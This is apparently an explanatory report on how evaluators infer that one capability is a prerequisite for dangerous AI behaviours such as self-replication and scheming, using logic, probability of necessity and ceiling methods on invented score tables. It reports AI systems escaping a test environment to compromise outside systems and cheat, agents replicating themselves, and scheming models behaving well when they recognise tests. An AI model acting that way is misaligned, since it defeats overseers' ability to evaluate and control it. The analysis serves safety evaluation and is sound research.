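# Establishing prerequisite capabilities for dangerous AI behaviours from observational evaluations

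## Why evaluators look for prerequisite capabilities

In AI safety, a prerequisite capability is a skill that an AI model must have before it can do something more dangerous. For instance, a model that cannot break into computers presumably cannot copy itself onto strangers' machines, though this claim fails if the model can persuade someone to reveal a password. Developers and government institutes rely on prerequisites when they judge whether a model is safe to release, because the simpler skill is usually easier to test. They rarely have proof that the skill is required, but they have a growing record of test scores for many models. It is an open question how much anyone can learn about prerequisites by comparing those scores.

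### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can cause serious harm or help a person cause it. Evaluators give the model a task and, if the task involves more than answering questions, tools such as a command line or a web browser. Software called a scaffold carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result. Some evaluators also give hints, or complete a step the model is stuck on, to see how well it does the rest. In one scenario from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an agent (a model acting through tools) works in a simulated computing environment where an automated process periodically scales down running services to free up resources. The evaluators watch whether the agent deploys copies of itself.

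A score is normally the share of attempts, or of steps, that succeed. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that a score is only evidence from which an evaluator infers a capability, and that the inference rests on assumptions few evaluators write down. In one of the models the paper borrows from educational testing, a test-taker with every skill a question requires still fails with some "slip" probability, and one without those skills still succeeds with some "guess" probability. With AI models, scores also contain systematic errors, because rewording a question or changing the surrounding context can consistently raise or lower them.

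Some of the largest shifts come from elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from that year. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

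A score reflects both the model and the set-up in which it was tested. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) therefore ask evaluators to document the system version, environment, task, elicitation procedure and success criteria. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A high score establishes that the model has the competence for that task, provided it did not cheat or guess. A low score may mean that the model lacks the competence, or only that it did not show it.

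The dangerous capabilities considered here, such as autonomous replication, sabotage and scheming, are mostly ones that a model could exercise with little human help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomous replication broadly, as the ability to create or maintain copies or variants of oneself in various circumstances. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) splits it into exfiltration, which is getting the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) onto an outside server, and adaptation, which is coping with the new environment there. Sabotage means deliberately spoiling work entrusted to the model while appearing to do it properly, for example by slipping a hidden flaw into a program. Scheming means pursuing a goal that conflicts with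 what the developers intend, and hiding the conflict from the people and monitoring systems that oversee the model.

The name of a dangerous behaviour can refer to what a model is able to do or to what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as, roughly, what a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency. For example, a model may know how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrain from doing so. A model that refuses a task scores zero on it, even though it may be able to do it, so some evaluators test a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make it refuse. Evaluators also can't infer a propensity from a capability score. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that put models under pressure to use harmful tools, found that general capability was largely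 decoupled from safety propensity.

Prerequisite claims are attractive largely because they are about capability. If a model cannot replicate itself, evaluators don't have to work out whether it would tend to do so.

### Why evaluators seldom test the target directly

An evaluator can test whether a model can replicate itself by letting it try. One success would show that it can, but failure is harder to interpret and takes far more trials. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a statistical test. An evaluator fixes a tolerable success rate p₀, runs n independent trials, counts the successes, and checks whether the true rate could still be as high as p₀. A model with success rate p₀ fails all n trials with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ, so if there are no successes, the evaluator needs an n large enough to bring this probability below,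 say, 5%. For p₀ = 1%, that means 299 consecutive failures. Running that many trials costs next to nothing on a quiz, but few evaluators could pay for it on a task that runs for hours on rented hardware with a person watching, and the result would hold only for the elicitation method they used.

A realistic trial can also do real damage. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real settings, and cites the incident as a reason they should not.

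Evaluators therefore tend to test the component capabilities. Uuk and colleagues reviewed two studies of self-replication in systems available up to mid-2025 and found that neither tested a model on a realistic chain of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection. They suspect that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may never be possible in responsible research. The capability has since advanced, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models can do both without human help.

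Some dangerous behaviours are nearly impossible to test for directly. A model that schemed competently would behave well in any test it recognised, and Bengio and colleagues write in the Safety Report that leading models now regularly recognise tests. Developers would also like to know what a model will be able to do before they train it, when there is no model to test.

Evaluators therefore look for something simpler to test in place of the target. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes threat simulations, which imitate the harmful scenario, from bottleneck assessments, which test the key capabilities that experts have identified. A bottleneck assessment is informative about safety only if the experts identified the right capabilities.

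### Two uses of a prerequisite

Here, Y is the target capability and X is the simpler one. X is a precursor if someone proposes that it comes before Y, and a prerequisite if Y actually cannot occur without it. Much of the literature does not distinguish the two. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) introduced "precursory capabilities" as small components that a model needs in order to unlock larger ones. It took the idea from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) calls them "but for" skills, without which an action is impossible, and sketches some for scheming. Defining prerequisites in this way gives no reason to think that a particular skill is one.

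*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* also makes a comparison with a thief, who needs both hand-eye coordination and a knowledge of locks to pick a lock. Almost everybody has the hand-eye coordination, so an investigator who tested suspects for it would clear almost nobody. Likewise, testing for a prerequisite is useful for ruling out models only if some models lack it.

If a model lacks a prerequisite for a dangerous capability, evaluators can rule that capability out. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer in *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify safety. The reasoning is that a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to be able to help build a bioweapon. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that this works only if success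 on the simpler task is necessary for success on the dangerous one, so an unanticipated route to the harm would break the argument. They think evaluators might be able to defend this condition for human misuse, since experts can study how human attackers work. They see no clear way to defend it for a model acting on its own, because the model might use means no human would.

The claim that a dangerous behaviour requires capability X also makes X a warning sign. Evaluators look for X in each new model, and if it appears, the developer stops or adds precautions before continuing. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) similarly recommends tracking precursors of loss of control. Its list includes autonomous replication, which another argument treats as the dangerous behaviour itself.

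Even if a dangerous capability Y requires a precursor X, X may give no warning, because both may first appear in the same model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this could happen if some third factor produced both, which would leave no time to act. Nor does the arrival of X mean that Y must follow, since Y may depend on other things that the model still lacks. But if Y doesn't require X, the problem is worse, because a developer could build a dangerous model while watching for a precursor that never appears. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* grants that some orderings look safe enough to assume (basic programming will probably come before complicated code with a hidden back door), but concludes that nobody can currently give a rigorous justification for assuming that a precursor will appear first.

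### Reading a requirement off a table of scores

An evaluator could justify the claim that X is a prerequisite for Y by removing X from a model that has both, through further training, and seeing whether Y disappears, or by adding X to a model that lacks both and seeing whether Y appears. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) applies this logic to models that handle images as well as text. Its method sets the state of one prerequisite subtask while holding the others fixed. The resulting score is a lower bound on the "probability of necessity", the chance that the outcome would have been different had that subtask been in a different state. The bound covers only subtasks already in the graph of prerequisites, so someone has to draw the graph first.

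Intervening on a whole skill takes a lot of work and usually requires access to a model's weights. In an observational evaluation, evaluators instead score models without changing them and look for a pattern, often in results that others have already published. The drawback is that models that differ in the suspected prerequisite also differ in size, training data and much else.

The figures below are invented. Seven models each tried twenty times to break into a test machine and twenty times to complete a full replication trial. Each also took a translation test.

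| Model | X: breaking into a machine | Y: full replication | Translating legal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0% | 42% |
| B | 15% | 0% | 50% |
| C | 30% | 0% | 58% |
| D | 55% | 10% | 71% |
| E | 70% | 0% | 75% |
| F | 75% | 35% | 84% |
| G | 90% | 60% | 92% |

Suppose a model has the precursor if it scores at least 50% on X, and has the target if it succeeds at all on Y. Models D, F and G have the target, and all three also have the precursor. E has the precursor but not the target, which is consistent with the claim that the target requires the precursor, since a model can meet one requirement and still fail because it lacks another. A counterexample would be a model with the target but not the precursor, and the table contains none.

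The table is too weak to show that replication requires breaking into machines. If the cut-off for X moves from 50% to 60%, D becomes a counterexample. The zeros are also uncertain. By the arithmetic above, twenty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of almost 14%, and a better scaffold might raise it further. If C could replicate, it would refute the claim, even though it scored zero. The table also covers only seven models, while the claim applies to all models, including ones nobody has built.

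In the last column, every model that can replicate scores above 70% on legal translation, and no model below that mark can replicate. By the same reasoning, replication requires skill in translating legal documents, which is implausible. Better models are better at most things, so many pairs of unrelated skills will show this pattern. Models A, B and C lack X, but they are weak in general, so their failure to replicate could have any cause. The informative case would be a model that is strong in general but poor at breaking into machines. If several such models failed to replicate, the claim would start to look credible.

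Social scientists have long had the same problem with countries and companies, and have built methods for it. Charles Ragin's 1987 book *The Comparative Method* introduced qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts cases into sets and works out their relations with Boolean algebra. *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016) notes that the method can handle numbers of cases on which regression may fail. Ceiling methods estimate how high the outcome can go at each level of the supposed prerequisite. Published applications of either approach to dangerous AI capabilities are hard to find. The closest work is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which uses about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new data points on model performance to estimate how high benchmark scores can go for a given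 amount of computing power in a model's initial training. Supporting a claim about prerequisites would require estimating these limits for each level of another skill instead of computing power.

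## What it means for one capability to be necessary for another

Suppose an evaluator claims that self-replication requires the ability to write working code. If each model either has or lacks each capability, the evaluator can sort any group of models into four cells. In this invented example, forty models each made one attempt to replicate.

| | Cannot write working code | Can write working code |
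|---|---|---|
| Replicated | 0 | 12 |
| Did not replicate | 10 | 18 |

The claim rules out only models in the upper-left cell, which replicate but can't write code. The eighteen models in the lower-right cell, which can code but didn't replicate, are compatible with it. Real models also fall in the lower-right cell. In the tests that *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 often broke into the target machine but never got a working copy of a model running on it, in 47 and 85 attempts respectively. If the lower-right cell were empty instead, that would support a different claim, that coding is sufficient for replication.

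If replication requires coding skill, then every model that replicates can write code (Y implies X). Equivalently, no model that lacks coding skill replicates (no X implies no Y). Both statements rule out a model that replicates but cannot write code. Evaluators who want to rule out replication use the second. Neither statement lets them infer replication from good coding, or poor coding from a failure to replicate.

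### Why an implication is not enough

In standard logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* points out that this rule, oddly, makes "if elephants have four legs, then the sun is made of gas" true just because both halves are true. Likewise, "replication implies skill in legal translation" was true of the seven models in the earlier table.

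Someone who calls coding a prerequisite also means that a lack of coding skill stops a model from replicating, so a replicator that lost the skill would fail. The encyclopedia entry separates the reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so. In one of its examples, a man called Lambert has a knack for picking good seminars. His presence is a reason for thinking that a seminar will be good, but it doesn't make the seminar good.

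A low coding score could be evidence that a model can't replicate itself even if poor coding isn't what prevents it. Small models might just be bad at both. An evaluator could still use the score to predict whether a model can replicate, but only while new models resemble the old ones. A model trained heavily on system administration and hardly at all on programming might replicate despite a low coding score, which couldn't happen if replication required coding ability.

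*Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* (Dul, 2026), a handbook on one of the ceiling methods, adds a causal direction to the logical claim that Y does not occur without X, by holding that X comes first and that its absence prevents Y. Dul accepts that the same data can fit several causal explanations, so the direction has to come from theory. An earlier defence of the method, *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) Does Exactly What It Should Do* (Dul, Vis and Goertz, 2018), concedes that NCA cannot conclusively establish causality on its own.

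### Kind, degree and exceptions

The claim about coding so far concerns necessity in kind, where a model either has the skill or doesn't. Necessity in degree means that reaching a certain level of Y requires at least a certain level of X. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report a pattern of this sort in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each at replication, and 11 succeeded at least once. All 11 had an underlying language model that averaged more than 39 on LiveBench, a benchmark that covers coding, mathematics, reasoning and other skills. If that threshold reflects a requirement, it is an example of necessity in degree.

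Pan and colleagues also report correlations, but these don't test whether one capability is necessary for another. The success rate had a correlation of 0.695 with coding scores and 0.694 with the overall average. A correlation measures how closely two scores rise together across all the models, so it can be high even when there are several counterexamples to necessity. These correlations also give no reason to single out coding, since the correlation with the overall average was almost identical.

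If debugging is necessary in kind for coding, and coding for replication, then debugging is necessary for replication. Dul notes that this inference can fail when the requirement is for a certain level of a capability. Suppose a model must be good at debugging to score 80% on a coding test, but only has to score 40% on that test to replicate. A model that can't debug at all might still score 40%.

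"No X, no Y" can be read deterministically or probabilistically. The deterministic reading is that no model ever replicates without coding skill, so one genuine counterexample refutes the claim. The probabilistic reading is that models without the skill are less likely to replicate, so the forbidden cell may contain relatively few models but need not be empty. Dul also defends a "typical" necessity, which is the deterministic rule with rare exceptions. An analyst first checks whether an exception is an error (perhaps the coding test underrated the model), and if it isn't, studies it as a special case. Dul doesn't define "rare" numerically, but says that many unexplained exceptions are grounds for rejecting the claim rather than reading it more leniently.

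Typical necessity is useful to a management researcher who wants to know what successful companies have in common. It is much less useful for ruling out a danger, because the rare exception may be the model the evaluator needed to catch. If a model lacks a capability that is typically necessary for replication, that can lower the estimate of risk, but it can't show that the model is unable to replicate.

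### How a true-looking claim can be empty or wrong

A claim that X is necessary may be true but useless because every model has X. All current language models can produce grammatical sentences, so the left-hand column of the table would contain no models, and the forbidden cell would be empty whether or not replication requires that ability. Coding is becoming similarly uninformative, at least if the bar is low, because nearly any recent model can write a short program that runs. An evaluator can set a harder test that some models will fail, such as repairing an unfamiliar installation that keeps crashing, but replication may not require that skill.

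The claim is just as uninformative when no model has Y. Before anyone had seen a model replicate, the top row would have been empty, and any capability would have counted as a prerequisite for replication.

In other cases X is part of what the evaluators mean by Y. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* counts a model as capable of self-replication only if it can hack a target, copy itself there and get the copy running, so "self-replication requires hacking" is true by definition. Pan and colleagues define self-replication as creating a separate, running copy with the same functionality on a device the system has access to. They gave each system the credentials for the new machine, and eleven systems replicated without hacking anything. The two studies differ here only in what they call replication. Coding would also become a requirement by definition if a test counted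 only copies that a model installed with a program it had written. That requirement would give little reassurance, because a model that spread by some other means would be just as hard to shut down.

The most serious problem for the coding claim is substitution, where something else does the job of X. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put AI agents in charge of an online service running on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. When traffic rose, an agent could add copies of itself with a ready-made scaling command. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did this in eight out of ten trials with its reasoning mode on. It had to read the load and choose the right command, but it didn't have to write a program. The copies exist whether the agent or Kubernetes is said to have done the replicating, so the distinction hardly matters for a safety decision.

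Pan and colleagues' systems had more to do, including working out the steps and installing packages that the researchers had deliberately left off a list. But the researchers had supplied the scripts that start the model and its agent software, so even here ready-made code replaced some of the coding. Agents can also find their own substitutes. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, some agents downloaded the model's weights from a public website, which nobody had suggested, instead of copying them from the machine they were on.

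Replication may therefore require either coding skill or a tool that replaces it, in which case neither is a prerequisite on its own. Evaluation scores can easily hide this. If none of the test environments contains the tool, no model with weak coding skill will replicate, and coding will look like a prerequisite until someone deploys such a model where the tool is available.

*Theory*, a chapter of an online book on necessary condition analysis, recommends testing whether X is necessary for Y by trying to imagine Y without X. If that is easy, the analyst can narrow the setting or broaden the condition. For example, an apple pie can be made without green apples, so the condition can be broadened to apples of any colour. For replication, the narrower claim might be that a model needs coding skill to copy itself onto a bare machine with no installation tools. That is more plausible, but it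 doesn't cover an ordinary cloud service, where such tools are common. The broader claim would be that a model needs either coding skill or a substitute for it, such as a helpful person or another AI model. This covers the cloud service too, but to rule out replication an evaluator would have to show that the model lacks coding skill and has no access to any substitute.

Finally, X may only come earlier in time. Models could summarise news articles years before any could replicate, but nobody considers summarising a prerequisite. Easier skills tend to appear before harder ones, whether or not the harder ones depend on them. *Theory* treats the right order in time as a first requirement for claiming causation, and the mechanism must still be explained. Order means more within a single run, where a model may write an installation script before its copy starts, and the copy then depends on what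 the script installed. When one generation of models can code and a later one can replicate, there may be no such dependence, and a developer could conceivably train a model in which the order is reversed.

### Parts of one route

People who investigate an event usually want to find its cause, which need not be a prerequisite. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also required inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Together these conditions were sufficient, but the others would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself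 unnecessary but sufficient.

In Mackie's notation the full set of conditions for the fire is "ABC or DEF or GHI", where each group of letters is one complete route to the result. A simplified version for replication might read:

(coding skill **and** access to a machine **and** a copy of the weights) **or** (a scaling command **and** permission to use it) **or** (a person willing to set up the copy)

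Coding is necessary only on the route to replication that begins with it. It would be a prerequisite of replication only if every route included it. Dul and colleagues call necessity within one combination of conditions "local" and necessity for the outcome itself "global".

Test logs make it easy to confuse what was necessary on one occasion with what is necessary in general. Suppose a model installed a copy of itself using a script it had written, and the run would plainly have failed without the script. Mackie would call the coding necessary "post factum", meaning that it belonged to every sufficient set of conditions actually present on that occasion. If the test environment left only one route open, every step on that route was necessary in this sense. More logs from the same environment would not reveal whether other routes exist elsewhere.

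Benchmarks with a pass mark raise a related difficulty. *INUS Conditions and Justification* describes a test of six questions on which five correct answers count as mastery. Of the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, seven show mastery. A person can miss any one question and still pass, yet answering each question correctly is an INUS condition of mastery. Similarly, if an evaluator declares a model capable of replication when it passes most of a set of sub-tasks, no single sub-task is a prerequisite for that verdict, because passes on others can make up for a failure. The model may still need every one of those skills to replicate in practice, since skill at starting a copy is no help if it has no copy to start.

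### The probability of necessity

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, defined the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that Y would not have occurred without X, given that both did occur. In the coding example, PN is the probability that a model that can code and has replicated would have failed to replicate if it had been unable to code.

Nobody can observe this directly, since every such model does have the skill. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that the frequencies in the table are enough under two assumptions:

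PN = [P(y|x) − P(y|not x)] / P(y|x)

Here P(y|x) is the share of coders that replicate, and P(y|not x) is the share of non-coders that do. One assumption is exogeneity, which means that coders and non-coders would replicate at the same rate if they all had coding skill, and also if they all lacked it. Random assignment of coding skill would ensure this. The other assumption is monotonicity, which means that gaining the skill never turns a success into a failure.

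In the table, 12 of the 30 coders (40%) replicated and none of the 10 non-coders did, so PN = (40% − 0) / 40% = 1. If one non-coder had replicated, PN would be (40% − 10%) / 40% = 75%. Exogeneity would then imply that 10% of the coders would have replicated even without coding, and monotonicity that these models are among the 40% that replicated with it. The other three quarters of the coders' successes would therefore depend on coding.

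When the forbidden cell is empty, exogeneity is the only assumption needed to calculate PN. It implies that no model would have replicated without coding, and monotonicity follows because coding can't prevent a replication that wouldn't have happened without it. Monotonicity has to be assumed separately only if an exception is found, and if it fails, the formula gives a lower bound on PN instead of its exact value. Tian and Pearl show that without exogeneity, observational data leave PN anywhere between 0 and 1, even if the cell is empty and monotonicity holds.

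For example, suppose the coding skill were removed from every model in the table and the trials were run again, and six of the former coders still replicated by using ready-made tools. Six of the original twelve successes would then not have depended on coding. Tian and Pearl's correction for this case adds [P(y|not x) − P(y if no model had X)] / P(x and y) to the formula. Here that term is (0 − 0.15) / 0.30, or −0.5, which lowers PN from 1 to 0.5 even though the forbidden cell in the original table is still empty.

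Exogeneity is a doubtful assumption for model scores because developers don't assign coding skill to models at random. More computing power and better data raise most scores together, including coding (the general capability factor). Models that can't code are therefore mostly weak in general, and their failures are little evidence of how a strong model would perform if it couldn't code.

Monotonicity is doubtful too, because extra skill or help can get in the way. A model that codes well might write an elaborate installer that breaks, while a weaker one would have run the script provided. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* doesn't assume monotonicity, and its results support that choice. In 10 of 12 models, performance on reasoning tasks was better when the researchers supplied wrong answers to the prerequisite subtasks than when they supplied none. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B replicated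 in nine out of ten trials with its reasoning mode off and eight with it on, so the more capable set-up did no better, though a difference of one trial is too small to show that reasoning made it worse.

If a model replicates in three trials out of ten, there is no fixed answer to whether it "would have" replicated. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies outcomes that remain random even when every background factor is fixed. For such outcomes, classical monotonicity is very demanding because it requires that, for any given set of background factors, success is either certain with X or impossible without it. The paper replaces it with the weaker condition that X never lowers the probability of success, and PN becomes a range instead of a single number. In the example where six former coders still replicate, the paper's formula gives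 a range from 50% to 87.5%.

Watson and Beckers also relax exogeneity by allowing the chance of having X to vary with the background factors up to a chosen limit. For AI models that limit would have to be high, because large models can nearly always code and very small ones often can't, and a limit that high makes the assumption useless. Their bounds also require experimental results as well as observed frequencies, and an observational evaluation supplies only the frequencies.

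PN also requires both capabilities to be recorded as yes or no, whereas model scores come in degrees. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends it to outcomes with several ordered levels, such as no, partial and full replication. But PN still applies only to cases in which X and Y both occurred. Even a PN of 1 would mean only that none of the twelve replicators in the table would have succeeded without coding. A prerequisite claim also has to cover the next model, which may have tools that those twelve lacked.

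## Ceiling methods: estimating how much of a skill is required

Ceiling methods test for necessity in degree by estimating how much of the precursor a model needs to reach a given level of the target. An analyst plots each model's score on the target (Y) against its score on the precursor (X) and draws a line along the top of the points. The line estimates the highest target score a model can reach at each level of the precursor. If the target requires the precursor, the upper-left corner of the plot should be empty, because a model there would score high on the target and low on the precursor.

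Jan Dul, a management researcher at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, introduced Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) for this purpose in 2016. Hundreds of published studies have used it since, many of them in business research, on questions such as whether innovation requires trust between a buyer and a supplier. NCA needs only two scores for each case, so an evaluator could apply it to published benchmark results.

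### Drawing the line

The eight models below are invented. Each has a score between 0 and 1 for breaking into machines and another for replicating itself.

| Model | X: breaking into machines | Y: replication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

NCA starts with a bounding box, the rectangle in which scores could lie. The analyst can set its sides using either the full range of the two scales or the range that the cases cover. Here the observed hacking scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 and the replication scores from 0 to 0.9, so the box has an area of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

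The next step is to find the "peers", the models that determine the ceiling. A peer has a higher target score than every model that is weaker on the precursor. Models 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are peers because each scores higher on replication than every model with a lower hacking score. Models 3, 5 and 7 are not peers because, for each of them, a model with a lower hacking score scores at least as high on replication.

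A staircase then joins the peers, running level from each peer to the hacking score of the next and then straight up. The ceiling is 0 for hacking scores from 0.1 to 0.2, then 0.1 as far as 0.4, then 0.3 as far as 0.6, and then 0.6 as far as 0.9, where it jumps to 0.9. Dul calls this line CE-FDH, for "ceiling envelopment – free disposal hull".

The free disposal hull comes from production economics, where Deprins and colleagues used it in 1984 to identify the most efficient producers. "Free disposal" is the assumption that producers can always waste materials or make less. If a workshop can make 100 chairs from a load of wood, it could also make 90 from the same load, or take a larger load, throw some away and still make 100. For AI models, the assumption is that extra skill never lowers the limit, so the line never falls. Model 6 scored 0.6 on both hacking and replication, so under this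 assumption a better hacker could also reach 0.6 on replication, even though model 7 managed only 0.5.

Economists use the hull to see how far each producer falls short of the best. *NCA's mathematical backgrounds*, a guide from Erasmus University's management research institute (ERIM), explains that NCA uses the same line to study the empty space above it. How the models are spread below the line does not affect the result.

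### Measuring the empty corner

The necessity effect size, d, is the empty area above the ceiling divided by the area of the box. The easiest way to calculate it is to add up the area under each step of the staircase, multiplying its width by its height:

(0.1 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.26

That leaves 0.72 − 0.26 = 0.46 above the line, so d = 0.46 / 0.72 = 0.64. *Predicting the Significance of Necessity* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2019) gives the usual labels for d: below 0.1 is small, 0.1 to 0.3 is medium, 0.3 to 0.5 is large, and above 0.5 is very large.

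By this standard the invented models show a very large effect, but d depends partly on the analyst's choices. If the box covers the full scales from 0 to 1, d rises slightly to 0.65. This box includes a strip to the left of 0.1 where nobody has tested a model, and the calculation counts the whole strip as empty.

The choice of scale matters more. Dul points out that converting a score from a fraction to a percentage leaves d unchanged, but stretching one part of the scale more than another changes it. Squaring each hacking score, for example, would lower d to 0.53, although the models would keep the same order and the same peers. Benchmark scales are fairly arbitrary, since scores depend on how many easy and hard questions the designers included. A difference in d between two precursors might therefore reflect only a difference between the two tests.

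### Reading off a requirement

Evaluators usually want to know how much hacking skill a model needs to become dangerous. A bottleneck table gives, for each target score, the lowest precursor score at which the ceiling is at least that high. For example, the staircase ceiling first reaches a replication score of 0.5 at a hacking score of 0.6.

With the staircase, the "required" score is the lowest precursor score among the models that reached the target level. Models 6, 7 and 8 all scored at least 0.5 on replication, and model 6 had the lowest hacking score of the three, at 0.6. The table therefore shows the lowest hacking score at which a model has succeeded so far, and we need an argument from outside the data to conclude that this score is required.

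The staircase follows every score exactly, including scores that are slightly wrong. NCA's other standard line, CR-FDH ("ceiling regression – free disposal hull"), smooths the staircase by fitting an ordinary least-squares line through the peers. For the eight models, this line is Y = −0.13 + 1.15X. A replication score of 0.5 then requires a hacking score of 0.54, and d falls from 0.64 to 0.50. Because the line runs through the peers, some cases lie above it, here model 6 and, very slightly, model 1. ERIM's *NCA's statistics* suggests that the straight line may do better when scores contain measurement error, and the staircase when the true limit isn't straight.

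The two lines can agree closely in a larger dataset. In *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, a 2026 study of students, their effect sizes differed by at most 0.012. All four conditions had modest effect sizes, between 0.11 and 0.17. Yet the bottleneck table showed no real requirement below 40% of the maximum autonomy score and steep ones near the top, where one condition had to reach 75.3% of its range. Because d averages over the whole box, it can be modest even when there is a strict requirement at one level of the outcome. The bottleneck table is therefore more useful than d for a safety decision, which depends on the requirement at the level where the target becomes dangerous.

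### What a ninth model does

Suppose a ninth model scores 0.3 for hacking and 0.7 for replication, well inside the previously empty corner. Models 4 and 6 stop being peers, and the staircase rises to 0.7 at a hacking score of 0.3 and stays there until the hacking score reaches 0.9. The area under it grows from 0.26 to 0.43, so d falls from 0.64 to 0.29 / 0.72 = 0.40. The hacking score required for a replication score of 0.5 falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

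| Replication score | Hacking score required: staircase, 8 models | Straight line, 8 models | Staircase, 9 models | Straight line, 9 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

An effect size of 0.40 still counts as large, although the hacking score required for a replication score of 0.5 has halved. The straight line is worse for this purpose. It puts the hacking score required for a replication score of 0.7 at 0.64, but model 9 reached 0.7 with a hacking score of 0.3. An evaluator who relied on the line would clear models as weak at hacking as model 9, which has already replicated.

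An analyst could also leave model 9 out. Dul uses a measure called purity to judge how seriously a case above the ceiling threatens the claim. Purity is the share of the region below and to the right of the case, within the box, that lies under the ceiling. Against the original staircase, model 9 has a purity of 0.25 / 0.42 = 0.60. In Dul's example guidelines, a value between 0.9 and 1 suggests noise and a lower value suggests a possible exception. Someone who claims only typical necessity may keep the old ceiling and report model 9 as a rare exception, but that doesn't help rule out a danger. For that purpose, the analyst has to move the ceiling if model 9's scores hold up in a second test.

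Model 9 could not have been predicted from the first eight models. Dul defines the true ceiling at a given level of a precursor as the highest target score a case could reach at that level if everything else were as favourable as possible. Estimating this ceiling correctly requires a sample that contains such favourable cases at each level of the precursor. Without them, the estimated ceiling is too low and d is too high. Dul argues that when the sample meets this condition, omitted factors can't bias the ceiling, so analysts don't need to control for them as they would in a regression.

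For replication, the favourable cases would be models that are strong in general but poor at breaking into machines. Developers have little reason to build such models, so the left-hand side of the plot mostly shows how far weak models get.

NCA analyses each precursor separately, with its own plot and ceiling, and the lowest ceiling applies. If a model's hacking score allows a replication score of up to 0.6 and its server-administration score allows up to 0.2, the model should not score above 0.2 on replication. NCA cannot express a requirement such as "hacking skill or a helpful person". If some models in the sample have little hacking skill but replicate with a person's help, they fill the low-hacking, high-replication corner of the plot, and NCA no longer finds a hacking requirement.

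### Empty corners that arise by chance

A corner can be empty just because few cases are likely to fall there. Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin (2017), in *Necessity as a Function of Skewness*, generated 245,000 artificial datasets in which X and Y were unrelated, and calculated d for each. They varied the number of cases and the skewness. A negatively skewed variable has mostly high scores and a few much lower ones, and a positively skewed variable has the reverse.

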